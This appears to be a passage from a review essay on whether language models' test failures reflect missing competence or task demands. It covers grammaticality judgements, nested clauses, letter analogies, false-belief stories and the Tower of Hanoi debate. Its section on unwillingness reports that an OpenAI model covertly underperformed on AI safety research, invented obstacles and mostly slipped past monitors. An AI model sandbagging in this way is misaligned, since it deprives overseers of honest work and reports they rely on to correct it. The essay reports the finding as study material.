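The word-prediction passages were public before the models' training ended, so the models may have memorised some of them. Hu and Frank had no strong reason to expect this to help one method more than the other. Memorisation might well favour the direct method, because a model reciting a passage goes straight to its last word, while a question interrupts the recitation. But the gap between the methods narrowed as models grew, whereas memorisation would tend to widen it, because larger models usually memorise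 more.

The experiments suggest that some small models had learned regularities in language that did not show in their answers to direct questions. The evidence that having to write an answer hid an ability to reason is weaker, because a model choosing from given answers can be right by guessing.

Hu and Frank admit that their idea of a demand is informal. They call demands light when a test resembles the model's training or narrows down the possible answers. In the same year, West and colleagues found that, across a range of models and tasks, models did better when they produced an answer than when they chose one, which is the opposite of what Hu and Frank's account suggests. Hu and Frank replied that West and colleagues had deliberately included wrong answers that were hard to reject.

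That is a reasonable explanation, and researchers could test it by replacing the hard wrong answers with easy ones. It also means choosing is not a light demand in itself, so researchers have to say which test is lighter before they see the scores.

### The dispute over grammar

The most direct objection to lighter tests arose in a debate over whether language models know English grammar. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked three OpenAI models, "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" They tested each model ten times on each of 80 sentences, half of them ungrammatical. They also gave the sentences to 80 native English speakers.

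The models got between 56 and 59 per cent right, and they mostly said yes. The discrimination measure from the naughty teddy tests, here the share of grammatical sentences a model accepts minus the share of ungrammatical ones, shows how little they were telling the sentences apart. The published accuracy and yes rates imply these figures:

| Model | Accepted grammatical sentences | Accepted ungrammatical sentences | Discrimination |
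|---|---|---|---|
| davinci2 | 69% | 51% | 18 points |
| davinci3 | 95% | 84% | 11 points |
| ChatGPT (February 2023) | 82% | 68% | 14 points |

The models also changed their answer roughly a fifth of the time when they were given the same sentence again. Dentella and colleagues argued that tiredness or distraction can make people's judgements vary, but that neither can explain the variation in models. However, models usually pick their words partly at random, and the experimenters left them on their default settings, so some of the variation may have come from the settings.

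Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, replied that the question tested whether a model knew what "grammatically correct" means as well as whether it knew grammar. For each of the 80 sentences, they wrote a second that differed only in the grammatical feature at issue, forming what linguists call a minimal pair, and compared the probabilities of the two. Davinci2 and davinci3 now got nearly everything right except for clauses nested inside one another, on which people had also scored below chance, at 47 per cent.

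They also pointed out that some of the supposed human errors were probably differences in usage. For example, 43 per cent of participants accepted sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which the original study had classed as wrong. The models had also been free to answer in any words, while people had to press one of two keys.

Hu and colleagues therefore gave the models the exact instructions people had received. The bias towards yes disappeared in every model except davinci2. Both davinci models still scored near chance, but the newer GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 outscored people under the original study's marking. This fits Hu and Frank's idea quite well, since the older models had the most trouble answering the question, even though they assigned higher probabilities to the right sentences.

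The newer models may also have succeeded because they had already seen the test sentences. These 80 sentences were online, and *Language in Vivo vs. in Silico* (2024) warns that later models may do better because of exposure to published tests.

### Whether the models had a gentler test

In *Reply to Hu et al*, Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) accused their critics of a double standard, because people had judged each sentence on its own while the models only had to favour one of a pair. They argued that if probability reflects grammar, a probability cut-off should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The best cut-off they found classified only 58 to 60 per cent of sentences correctly, about the same as the models' original answers.

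They also found that the reply "I will be meeting with John and Karen C" had counted as correct because it ended with the letter for "correct". It should not have counted, but Leivada and colleagues do not say how often this happened or which model wrote the reply, so it is hard to tell how much the error matters.

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explained why a cut-off should fail even if a model knows the grammar. A sentence's probability depends on how likely anyone is to express that message, as well as on whether the sentence is grammatical. In simplified form:

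log P(grammatical sentence) ≈ log P(message)

log P(ungrammatical version) ≈ log P(message) − penalty for the error

Suppose that one message has a probability of 10⁻⁹ and another, much rarer, has a probability of 10⁻¹⁵, and that a grammatical error makes a sentence a thousand times less likely:

| | Grammatical | With an error |
|---|---|---|
| **Common message** | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹² |
| **Rare message** | 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻¹⁸ |

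The grammatical sentence is more likely in both pairs. But the common message with an error is still more likely than the rare message without one, so no probability cut-off can sort all four sentences correctly. In a real example, the small model GPT-2 assigned a lower probability to "The moons emerge" than to "The moon emerge", presumably because people seldom write about more than one moon.

Hu and colleagues tested this account on about 280,000 pairs of sentences in English and Chinese. As predicted, when one sentence in a pair was more probable, the other tended to be too. For English, they also measured how well probability separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences when they were not compared in pairs. They calculated the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.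 It never exceeded 0.75, even after they corrected for sentence length or how common the words were. When the sentences were compared in pairs, the models gave the grammatical one a higher probability about 80 per cent of the time.

One prediction was that differences in probability would match people's judgements less well when the two sentences were less alike in meaning. This held in English but not in Chinese.

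Under their explanation, a model that knows grammar can still fail the cut-off test. A model that knew no grammar would also fail, so the failure is weak evidence either way. The case for grammatical knowledge rests on the pairs, but *Language in Vivo vs. in Silico* objects that a model may prefer the likelier sentence without recognising that the other is wrong. For example, a model could prefer "every child has" to "every child have" just because "child has" is the more common pair of words.

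Researchers can test that explanation with sentences in which common word pairs favour the ungrammatical verb. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the verb comes straight after a singular noun, so a model that relied on neighbouring words should prefer "is". If it prefers "are" across many such sentences, word pairs cannot explain its success. Lazareva and colleagues used the same kind of control with crows.

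The charge of double standards is harder to dismiss when researchers conclude that models are "human-like". Firestone's third guideline allows different tests for different subjects, and we can't read probabilities directly from a person's brain. Good results on minimal pairs are evidence that a model has learned a grammatical distinction, but they don't show that it can judge a single sentence as reliably as a person can, and the evidence is that davinci2 and davinci3 could not.

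In a similar dispute, an earlier study reported that models were worse than people at understanding simple statements. In *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*, Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025) made the test harder for people by not letting them reread a statement after seeing the question about it. People's scores fell significantly, and the model Falcon-180B-Chat did better than they did.

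Goldberg and colleagues also found that the earlier study's marking of open-ended answers had underestimated the models. The rereading experiment shows that people had an advantage in the original comparison, but it may put them at a disadvantage instead, because a language model does not have to remember the statement and can still draw on every word of it when it answers.

### Three reasons a competent model might fail

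Millière and Rathkopf drew a general account from such cases, published in its final form in 2026. They use the term "auxiliary oversight" for blaming a failure on missing competence and overlooking other possible causes. Task demands, such as having to answer a question about grammar, are one kind of cause.

Another task demand is a limit on how much computation the model can do before it answers. The task itself is unchanged, but the model has too few steps to finish it, like a student who has to do a long sum without paper. Theoretical work has shown that language models of the usual design cannot solve many step-by-step problems in a single calculation. Letting a model write out intermediate steps improves its results substantially, and newer models learn to do this in training.

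Writing out steps also puts the reasoning into words, which might help or hinder. To separate this effect from that of extra computation, Millière and Rathkopf ran an experimental model that can repeat its internal calculations without writing anything. They gave it a sentence about someone who tried to make lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because something was too big. The model identified the "jars" as too big after only a few repetitions, but switched to "glow sticks" after more. This was a single example, but other researchers had found that the same model scored higher on reasoning tests with more repetitions.

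The third cause is interference, in which one process inside the model blocks another that could have produced the right answer. The best evidence comes from small networks that learned modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock (9 + 5 = 2). Nanda and colleagues found that a network could develop a general method while still holding answers memorised in training. These answers kept causing errors on new sums until later training removed them.

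A critic could say that a method so easily disrupted is just a fragile ability. Millière and Rathkopf answer that researchers can isolate the general method from the memorised answers, so the competence is there even when something suppresses it. This argument is convincing for a small network that does one kind of sum. In a large model, interference could become an excuse for any failure unless researchers find the process responsible, turn it off and show that the model then succeeds. Millière and Rathkopf also warn that a pattern researchers find inside a model may have little effect on what the model does.

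The final version defines competence by "fair testing conditions" instead of ideal ones. Conditions are fair when no auxiliary factor interferes. This definition excludes lucky successes, but researchers can still disagree about which factors are auxiliary.

### Different methods for the same task

Millière and Rathkopf also describe a bias in how people interpret a model's success, which they call mechanistic chauvinism. It is the assumption that a model lacks real competence because it solves a problem differently from people. They argue that a model can add if its method works for any numbers, even if people use a different method.

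This resembles Buckner's anthropofabulation, but it concerns the process behind an answer rather than an exaggerated standard of performance. Millière and Rathkopf see it in linguists who deny that language models have any real knowledge of syntax because the models are statistical systems that learned to predict words. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) reviews evidence that such models can learn the hierarchical structure of sentences, in which phrases sit inside larger phrases. Some of this evidence comes from experiments that intervene on a model's internal workings, which makes it stronger than test scores alone.

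One could reply that humans are the natural standard because they are the only undisputed example of thinking with language. Millière and Rathkopf accept human abilities as a starting point for deciding what to look for, but not as a condition that every other system has to meet.

Rejecting an unusual method is not always chauvinism. Claude solved a grid puzzle by taking the second smallest of the rarest numbers, and rejecting that rule is reasonable because it worked by coincidence and would fail on other grids. A method should be judged by whether it keeps working when the problems change. But some linguists want to know how people produce language, so a difference in method matters to them even if the model's method is completely reliable.

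### Testing models that keep their probabilities private

Many of the lighter tests need word probabilities that companies no longer provide. Two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper, OpenAI stopped letting users obtain the probability of any chosen word from one of its models. Hu and Levy had already left out ChatGPT and GPT-4 because they could not get these probabilities, and Hu and Frank tested only models that anyone could download. Researchers can still compare the probabilities of minimal pairs on downloadable models, but the results may not hold for private ones.

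Other methods use only the model's written answers. Qiu, Duan and Cai (2024), in *Grammaticality Representation in ChatGPT as Compared to Linguists and Laypeople*, tested ChatGPT on 148 grammatical phenomena with three tasks. ChatGPT rated a sentence against a reference sentence, rated it on a seven-point scale, or chose the more grammatical of a pair. People can do all three tasks, so this approach avoids the complaint that people and models are held to different standards. The model still has to understand the question, but this should matter less for a model trained to answer questions than it did for Hu and Frank's base models.

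A researcher can also give a private model the same answer options as people, include worked examples, or let it reason for longer, and see whether its score rises. Asking the same question repeatedly and counting how often the model picks each answer gives a rough idea of its preferences. But if the model still fails, nobody outside the company can check whether its probabilities favoured the right answer.

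Researchers can also make a task harder. *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which seven models had to do arithmetic while answering questions about sentences. The experiment could include private models such as GPT-4o and o4-mini because the extra load came entirely from the prompt.

The researchers first tested the models without the arithmetic and dropped any sentence type on which a model scored below 80 per cent. If a model interprets a sentence correctly on its own but not while adding numbers, the failure cannot simply mean that it lacks the ability. Some sentences described plausible events and others implausible ones. A model that falls back on guessing what usually happens should lose accuracy mainly on the implausible sentences, where that guess is wrong.

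## Four disputed failures of language models

Researchers have argued for several years over tests that language models fail and people pass. In the best-known disputes, some researchers attributed the failure to a particular demand of the test, and they or others then removed that demand to see whether the score rose. The evidence supported this explanation much better for some failures than for others.

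### Verbs inside nested clauses

An English verb agrees with its subject even when other nouns come between them. *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2021) tested whether four sizes of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, follow this rule in sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red". In this sentence, "are" has to agree with "keys" and "holds" with "man". The paper compared the probabilities that each model gave to the right and wrong forms of each verb.

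When Lakretz and colleagues left out "near the cabinet", the largest GPT-2 made almost no errors. With such a phrase included, every model fell below chance on the inner verb in one condition, where the singular noun "man" came between two plural nouns. In "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are ...", the models preferred "hold" to "holds". They still did better than chance on "are", although it was further from its subject. In an earlier study, Italian speakers also found the inner verb harder, but they stayed above chance. Lakretz and colleagues concluded that the models fell short at recursion, the processing of one structure inside another of the same kind. The final version of their paper appeared in 2022. According to Millière, the much larger GPT-3 failed in the same condition.

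The researchers had read the probabilities directly, so having to answer a question about grammar could not explain this failure. Andrew Lampinen attributed it to a lack of preparation. The Italian speakers had received instructions, examples and feedback, while the models were given each sentence without any introduction. Lampinen therefore tested two sizes of a model called Chinchilla, placing a few example sentences before each test sentence. Lappin (2026) summarises the results, published in 2024, in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*. With two examples, the smaller model did at least as well as people, and the larger one did better than people on almost all the nested structures. Eight examples raised both models' scores further.

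A sceptic might say that the examples taught the models the construction rather than just showing them the task. Lampinen answered that people had received more examples and information than the two-example prompt contained. He also reanalysed the human data and found that even trained people performed near chance the first few times they met the hardest sentences. This justifies treating people and models alike, but both may have been learning during the test.

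Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, ruled out that possibility for newer models. They gave 31 models a few example questions that contained none of the difficult structures, then asked about doubly nested sentences. For example, after "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat", they asked "Who did the student like?" (the teacher). OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 got 98 per cent right, while people got 32 per cent.

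This time the test was harder for the people than for the models. The people saw one word at a time, for 0.4 seconds each, and could not look back. They then had five seconds to answer, and a late answer counted as wrong. The models had the whole sentence available throughout. The gap between 98 and 32 per cent is therefore weak evidence about who knows more grammar. But a score of 98 per cent is hard to reconcile with an inability to process nested clauses.

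A model might still answer such questions by guessing what usually happens. Anyone who knows about dogs and cats can say who chased whom in "The cat that the dog chased meowed" without following the grammar. *Sparks of Pure Competence in LLMs* (Hardt, 2025) reported that GPT-4 stayed accurate with three or four levels of nesting, but did not control for such guessing. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) controlled for it with 360 sentences containing one to six nested clauses. Half described plausible events, and half used the same structure to describe odd ones, such as "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail". A model that follows the grammar should do equally well on both.

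They tested three models, each with and without written reasoning. These are the scores of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the easiest questions, which asked what somebody did or who did something to whom:

| Nested clauses | No reasoning, plausible | No reasoning, odd | Reasoning, plausible | Reasoning, odd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 95% | 100% | 99% |
| 3 | 84% | 67% | 98% | 93% |
| 6 | 81% | 43% | 95% | 92% |

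Without reasoning, Claude depended more on plausibility as the nesting deepened, but this dependence almost disappeared when it reasoned. The other two models, from Google and DeepSeek, also improved with reasoning, but more on the plausible sentences, so they still depended on plausibility.

Katzir claims in *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) that there is no reason to think more time or memory would change how current models handle nested clauses. Claude's score on the most deeply nested odd sentences rose from 43 to 92 per cent when it had room to write out its reasoning, which is the kind of change such a claim rules out. Amouyal and colleagues similarly found that two small Qwen models gained 33 and 35 points on doubly nested sentences when they could reason first. The smallest Qwen model lost 27 points, so writing out reasoning can itself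 be a demand on a very weak model.

Even with reasoning, Claude got only about 60 per cent of the hardest questions about six nested clauses right. Some of the errors may be due to the questions themselves. For one of them, the reader has to give the consequence of the dog's involvement in "The dog that the mailman startled barked", and the expected answer is "none". Someone who answered that the dog barked would be marked wrong for reasons that have little to do with syntax. Madhusudan and colleagues tried the questions on only 24 people, three for each sentence, which is too few to show how well people do.

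Evidence now contradicts the claim that models of this design cannot process nested clauses. Lampinen gave a specific explanation for the low scores, and the scores rose when he acted on it. Researchers still disagree about how much models rely on plausibility in sentences so deeply nested that people almost never write them.

### Analogies in an altered alphabet

In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or outperformed university students on several kinds of analogy. One kind used strings of letters. If a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to? Most people say i j k m. Critics suspected that GPT-3 was continuing familiar sequences from its training text. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, therefore put the alphabet in a random order and set new problems with it. Two stretches of the new alphabet are enough for an example:

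- the first ten letters: x y l k w b f z t n
- the 13th to the 18th: q a h v g m

Suppose that q a h v changes to q a h m. What should k w b f change to? The first three letters stay the same, and the last moves from v to m, two places further on (v, g, m). Two places after f is t (f, z, t), so the answer is k w b t.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave problems of this general kind to 263 people and three OpenAI models. In some problems they altered the alphabet, either by moving 2 to 20 letters or by replacing the letters with symbols. On the simplest problems, averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75 per cent right, GPT-3 49 per cent, GPT-4 45 per cent and GPT-3.5 35 per cent. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models did much worse with the altered ones, especially those made of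 symbols. On the most complicated problems, people got only 26 per cent right and GPT-4 20 per cent, so those problems are little help in comparing them.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the altered alphabet required counting. A solver has to find where v and m come in the list, and language models at the time were bad at counting list items. Webb and colleagues tested this by letting GPT-4 write and run code. Without being told to, it used the code to look up the letters' positions. In the example above, the positions 12, 13, 14 and 15 became 12, 13, 14 and 17 (the program counts from zero). GPT-4 did about as well as people when it could run code and significantly worse when it couldn't. The results were nearly the same with a second, newly made-up alphabet, so GPT-4 had not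 simply memorised the published problems.

This was a proper test of the excuse, but Webb and colleagues varied the opportunity to reason as well as access to code. They told GPT-4 without code to give only the answer, whereas GPT-4 with code could reason at length first. Some of the improvement may have come from the reasoning. A third version, with reasoning but no code, would have separated the effect of reasoning from that of code.

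One detail does point to counting. In ten problems, GPT-4 had to extend a sequence by skipping a letter. It got nine wrong, and the one it got right was the only one in which it had used code to measure the size of the step in the example.

The excuse holds only if counting is separate from reasoning by analogy, as Millière and Rathkopf think it is. They note that people also have to keep track of how many places to move, but can look back at the printed alphabet while doing so. Someone who sees that the last letter moves two places, but miscounts and answers k w b n, has understood the analogy. Numbering the letters would prevent this mistake without teaching the solver anything about analogies.

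But the solver also has to discover that the step is two places, which is part of the analogy. In the nine failures, GPT-4 applied the wrong rule, with a step of one place instead of two, which is a different mistake from misapplying the right rule. Counting is therefore separate from the analogy when the solver applies the rule, but much harder to separate while the solver is still looking for it.

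Lewis and Mitchell had also checked whether the models could name the letter before or after a given one in the altered alphabet, and the models usually could. This makes it less plausible that task demands explain the failures on problems with a step of one place, where GPT-4 without code also did worse than people. A defender of the models could answer that finding one letter on request is easier than keeping track of several at once.

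Removing the counting also removes some of what the altered alphabet was meant to test. Hodel and West had scrambled the letters so that the models could not rely on a familiar order. Code that replaces letters with their positions restores a familiar order, that of ordinary numbers. The result shows that GPT-4 could turn an unfamiliar problem into a familiar one without being told to, which many people would call reasoning by analogy, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 could reason directly about an unfamiliar sequence.

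Counting can't explain another of Lewis and Mitchell's results. They used grids of digits with one cell left blank, and moved the blank away from its usual place at the bottom right:

| | Blank at the bottom right | Blank elsewhere | Symbols instead of digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 72% | 77% | 70% |
| **GPT-4** | 81% | 48% | 79% |

When Lewis and Mitchell asked GPT-4 where the blank was, it gave the right position in all nine cases, so it had not overlooked the change in layout. Unfamiliar symbols made little difference here. Perhaps the model did well with the usual layout because the answer came at the end, where it only had to continue the text, as it was trained to do. That would be a new way to excuse the failure, and it would have to be tested separately.

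All of these results are now historical. Lewis and Mitchell did not test models trained to reason before answering, which write out the intermediate steps that GPT-4 had to leave out when it gave only the answer. But changing the symbols still lowered GPT-5.2's scores on Beger and colleagues' grid puzzles, which did not require looking up positions in an alphabet.

### False beliefs and the word "thinks"

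Michal Kosinski began giving written false-belief tests to language models shortly after ChatGPT appeared. In an early draft from February 2023, he reported that a version of GPT-3.5 solved most of them. The tests included stories like Maxi's and others about containers with misleading labels. In one, Sam finds a bag labelled "chocolate" that is full of popcorn. She can't see inside, so she should expect chocolate.

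Tomer Ullman replied within weeks in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). He made small changes that reversed the right answer, such as making the bag transparent. Sam could now see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still predicted that she would believe the bag contained chocolate. This suggested that the model was repeating the usual ending of a familiar story. Moore and Frye had used the same method when they had the naughty teddy add or remove a counter.

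A false-belief test has to require attention to what the character can see, because that is how the reader works out what she believes. This demand is part of the ability being tested, even though one could object that the altered story tests whether the reader notices the single word "transparent".

In the final version of his study, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), Kosinski used a much stricter test. Each of 40 tasks contained a false-belief story, three similar stories in which the character's belief was true, and reversed versions of all four. A model solved a task only if it answered correctly about all eight stories. GPT-4 solved 75 per cent of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do, and the older GPT-3.5 models solved 20 per cent. A model that always gave the standard answer would have scored zero, so GPT-4 must have been responding to at least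 some of the facts that determine what a character believes.

*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 and two other models with 1,907 people on a wider range of tests. GPT-4 did as well as people on tests of false beliefs but badly on tests of social blunders. In one story, Lisa visits Jill's new home and calls the curtains horrible, not knowing Jill has just bought them. When the researchers asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, GPT-4 tended to reply that the story didn't include that information.

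The story did not explicitly say whether Lisa knew. Strachan and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 had inferred what she probably knew but avoided stating anything the story left open. When they asked instead whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or that she didn't, the failure disappeared. The original question had tested GPT-4's readiness to commit to a conclusion as well as its ability to reach one.

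The same follow-up exposed an error in the other direction. Meta's model LLaMA2-70B had done better than people on the original question. But when the researchers changed the stories so that the speaker probably did know, LLaMA2 still tended to say that the speaker didn't. It had succeeded because it was biased towards answering that the speaker didn't know, which is the right answer in every story about a social blunder.

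In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) looked for such biases in 17 open models, whose internal workings anyone can examine. They used 12 stories in which one person puts an object somewhere and another moves it. Each story had 16 versions, making 192 in all. In half of the versions, the first person was away during the move and so had a false belief about where the object was. In the other half, the first person watched the move and had a true belief. The test sentence said either that the first person "thinks" the object is in a certain place or that the person "goes" to get it from there. They also varied the order in which each story mentioned the two places, so that a model could not succeed by always choosing the first or the last.

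They then compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the old place and the new one. An earlier study had found that GPT-3 did better on false beliefs with "thinks" than with "goes", which made "thinks" look like the less demanding wording. The true-belief stories make it possible to check. The discrimination measure from the naughty teddy tests is here the share of false-belief stories for which the model chose the old place, minus the share of true-belief stories for which it did so. The published scores for three sizes of a model called OLMo 2, before its developers trained it to follow instructions, give these figures:

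| Parameters | Wording | Right, false belief | Right, true belief | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | "goes" | 4% | 100% | 4 points |
| 7 billion | "thinks" | 56% | 69% | 25 points |
| 13 billion | "goes" | 54% | 90% | 44 points |
| 13 billion | "thinks" | 94% | 19% | 13 points |
| 32 billion | "goes" | 83% | 75% | 58 points |
| 32 billion | "thinks" | 98% | 35% | 33 points |

With "thinks" instead of "goes", the two larger models improved on false-belief stories mostly because they chose the old place more often whatever the character had seen, and they distinguished the two kinds of story less well. A researcher who used only false-belief stories would have missed this and concluded that "thinks" had revealed an ability that "goes" had hidden. "Thinks" did help the 7-billion-parameter model a little.

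Kouwenhoven and colleagues trace this to how people use the word "thinks". A speaker who knows that Bo went to the store would normally say that Alex "knows" it. Saying that Alex "thinks" so suggests that Alex may be wrong. A model that has learned this pattern will tend to choose the place where the object isn't, which is right for false beliefs and wrong for true ones.

They tested the explanation by changing the internal activity of an OLMo 2 model trained to follow instructions. They measured how this activity differed between the "thinks" and "goes" versions of the stories. Adding this difference while the model read a "goes" story made it do better on false beliefs and worse on true ones. Subtracting the difference had the opposite effects. This is stronger evidence than test scores alone because it shows that the pattern inside the model affects its answers.

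The word is probably a task demand in the true-belief stories, because the wording hints at a mistake that nobody has made. Adults also find these stories slightly harder. Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür similarly found that children failed some true-belief controls, apparently because the question was strangely obvious. But a reader who understands the story should be able to override the hint, and people did this much better than these models.

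Training models to follow instructions made them less sensitive to the wording of false-belief stories, while training them to reason made them more sensitive. Models with more parameters did better on false-belief stories and worse on true-belief ones. All 17 models were open, so the results may not hold for the strongest private models.

*LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) compares models that accept both pictures and text with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 on the same tasks, including stories about beliefs and emotions. Larger models were more accurate. On the stories, their errors were most like those of more able children, while the smallest models' errors were more like those of less able children. This suggests some resemblance between models and children, but similar mistakes can have different causes.

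Ullman's alterations showed that early successes did not prove an understanding of belief, and Kosinski's controls then ruled out the crudest explanation of GPT-4's success. Researchers now dispute how much a model's answers depend on what a character could have known, and how much on wording that usually accompanies mistaken beliefs. Only tests that also include characters with true beliefs can distinguish these two influences.

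### Long puzzles and running out of room

In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study of models that write out long reasoning before they answer. The researchers tested the models on puzzles that could be made longer without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, where the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The models solved small towers, but their accuracy fell to almost zero by about ten discs. Shojaee and colleagues took this as evidence of a basic limit on how the models reason.

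The number of moves grows very quickly. To move n discs, the solver has to move the top n − 1 to the spare peg, then move the largest disc, then move the n − 1 back on top of it. If M(n) is the smallest possible number of moves, then

M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1

This gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, or 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n discs. Ten discs need 1,023 moves and 15 need 32,767. The models had to list every move, and a single wrong one counted as failure.

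Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which lists Anthropic's model Claude Opus as an author. He argued that the models had reached the limit on how much they could write. Shojaee and colleagues had allowed up to 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). If a move takes about ten tokens, the solution for 15 discs takes more than 300,000, so no model could have passed. Lawsen also asked models to write a short program that prints the moves for 15 discs, and they did well.

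The token limit plausibly explains failure with 15 discs, but it is a weak explanation for failure with ten, because listing those moves takes only about 10,000 tokens. The models also need tokens for reasoning, but Shojaee and colleagues had reported that models wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached the point of collapse, even with plenty of tokens left. Writing a program is also an easier test in one respect, because programs for the Tower of Hanoi are common in textbooks and online. It shows that a model knows the method, whereas the original test measured whether the model could carry it out.

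Shojaee and colleagues had partly tested that too. They gave the models the method in the prompt, and the models still failed at about the same number of discs. Having to discover the method was therefore not the main obstacle.

A small error rate could account for much of the collapse. Suppose, for illustration, that a model gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time, whatever the length of the puzzle:

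| Discs | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 88% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | Practically zero |

The model never gets worse at choosing a move, but the graph of its scores looks as if its reasoning has suddenly broken down. Whether this counts as a lack of competence depends on the ability being tested. Requiring 1,023 perfect moves is a suitable test of whether a model can complete a job with that many steps, but not of whether it understands the puzzle.

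Lawsen's other objection, that some of the river-crossing puzzles were impossible, was decisive. In these puzzles, several people and their bodyguards have to cross in a small boat, and nobody may be with another person's bodyguard unless their own is there too. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, there is no solution. Shojaee and colleagues included such cases and counted the models' answers as failures, which was a fault in the test.

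Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues retested models on both puzzles later in 2025, in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. When they used only solvable river crossings, models solved some with more than 100 pairs. This is less impressive than it sounds, because if the boat holds four, any number of pairs can cross by repeating a short routine. But it does remove the evidence of collapse that came from the impossible cases.

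For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked the models for only a few moves at a time, so the length of the answer could no longer be the obstacle. The models still began to fail at around eight discs. Lawsen's explanation therefore accounts for the failures on the largest towers, but not for some of the failures on smaller ones.

A few months later, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues reported a much longer correct solution in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). They split the 20-disc Tower of Hanoi puzzle into single moves. For each move, they gave a model the current position and the strategy, collected several separate answers, and chose among them by majority vote. The system made all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake.

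This supports the view that a model that can make each move may still fail because small errors add up. But the researchers' program kept track of the puzzle and supplied the strategy, so the test measured only whether models could apply that strategy reliably. It doesn't show that one model, working alone, could keep track of the whole puzzle.

The original study supports a narrower claim than its title suggests. In 2025, some reasoning models could not reliably carry out a long procedure on their own, even when given the method, and more space to write their answers did not fully solve the problem. Meyerson and colleagues overcame this limit by reorganising the work, without using a more capable model.

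### Failure through unwillingness

All these excuses assume that the subject is trying to pass, which people who test animals have never been able to take for granted. Millière and Rathkopf point out that an animal may fail the mirror test, in which it has to notice a mark on its own body, because it doesn't care enough about the mark to remove it. Macphail had the same worry about motivation when he asked how anyone could make a goldfish and a rat equally hungry.

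Unwillingness can also be used to excuse any failure. Von Osten's supporters used this excuse when they said Hans had lost respect for questioners who didn't know the answer. To test whether a subject is unwilling rather than unable, a researcher has to keep the task the same and change only the subject's reason for doing it.

OpenAI reported a comparison of this kind in November 2026, in "Covert underperformance on safety research tasks". OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some AI safety research without saying so, and that staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10 per cent of the graded items when the work was described as safety research, and about 16 per cent when it was described as research on making AI more capable.

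The tasks were matched, so a lack of coding ability can't explain the difference. Confusion over the safety description is an unlikely explanation, because it should also have affected an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, where OpenAI found essentially no gap. OpenAI also found that the drop occurred alongside the model's ethical doubts. "Unwillingness" is a reasonable name for this pattern if it means only that the model does worse when the stated purpose changes, not that it has feelings about the matter.

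The model completed more than a third fewer items under the safety description. But it also failed about 84 per cent of the items when the description gave it no such reason to hold back, so this kind of unwillingness explains only a small part of its failures. The rest could be due to a lack of ability or some other demand of the tasks.

OpenAI says an open refusal would arguably have been right for many tasks of this sort, such as teaching models to evade monitoring. A refusal would also have been easier for a tester to interpret, because it would have shown that the model was unwilling rather than unable. A silent drop in quality is harder to notice, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this one. According to OpenAI, the gap grew during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful results, but the company did not find the exact cause.

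## Who had to prove what: the cases compared

| Case | Default conclusion | Who had to supply evidence | What moved the dispute | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clever Hans and arithmetic | Able, after public success | Sceptics | Questioners who did not know the answer; deliberate head movements | No evidence of arithmetic |
| Chimpanzees and what others see | Unable, after the begging tests | Those who credited them | Competition for food; barriers they had tried themselves | Probably some grasp; how much is disputed |
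| Nim Chimpsky and grammar | Open, because chimpanzees cannot speak | Those who denied it, then those who claimed it | Sign language; video of the teachers | Absence is the better conclusion |
| Children and number conservation | Absent before about six | Those who credited younger children | New wording; counting practice | Some four- and five-year-olds conserve |
| Infants and hidden objects | Absent before about eight months | Those who credited younger infants | Looking times; reaching in the dark | Probably some knowledge by five months |
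| False belief before age four | Absent | Those who credited younger children | Looking studies, then failed replications | Open |
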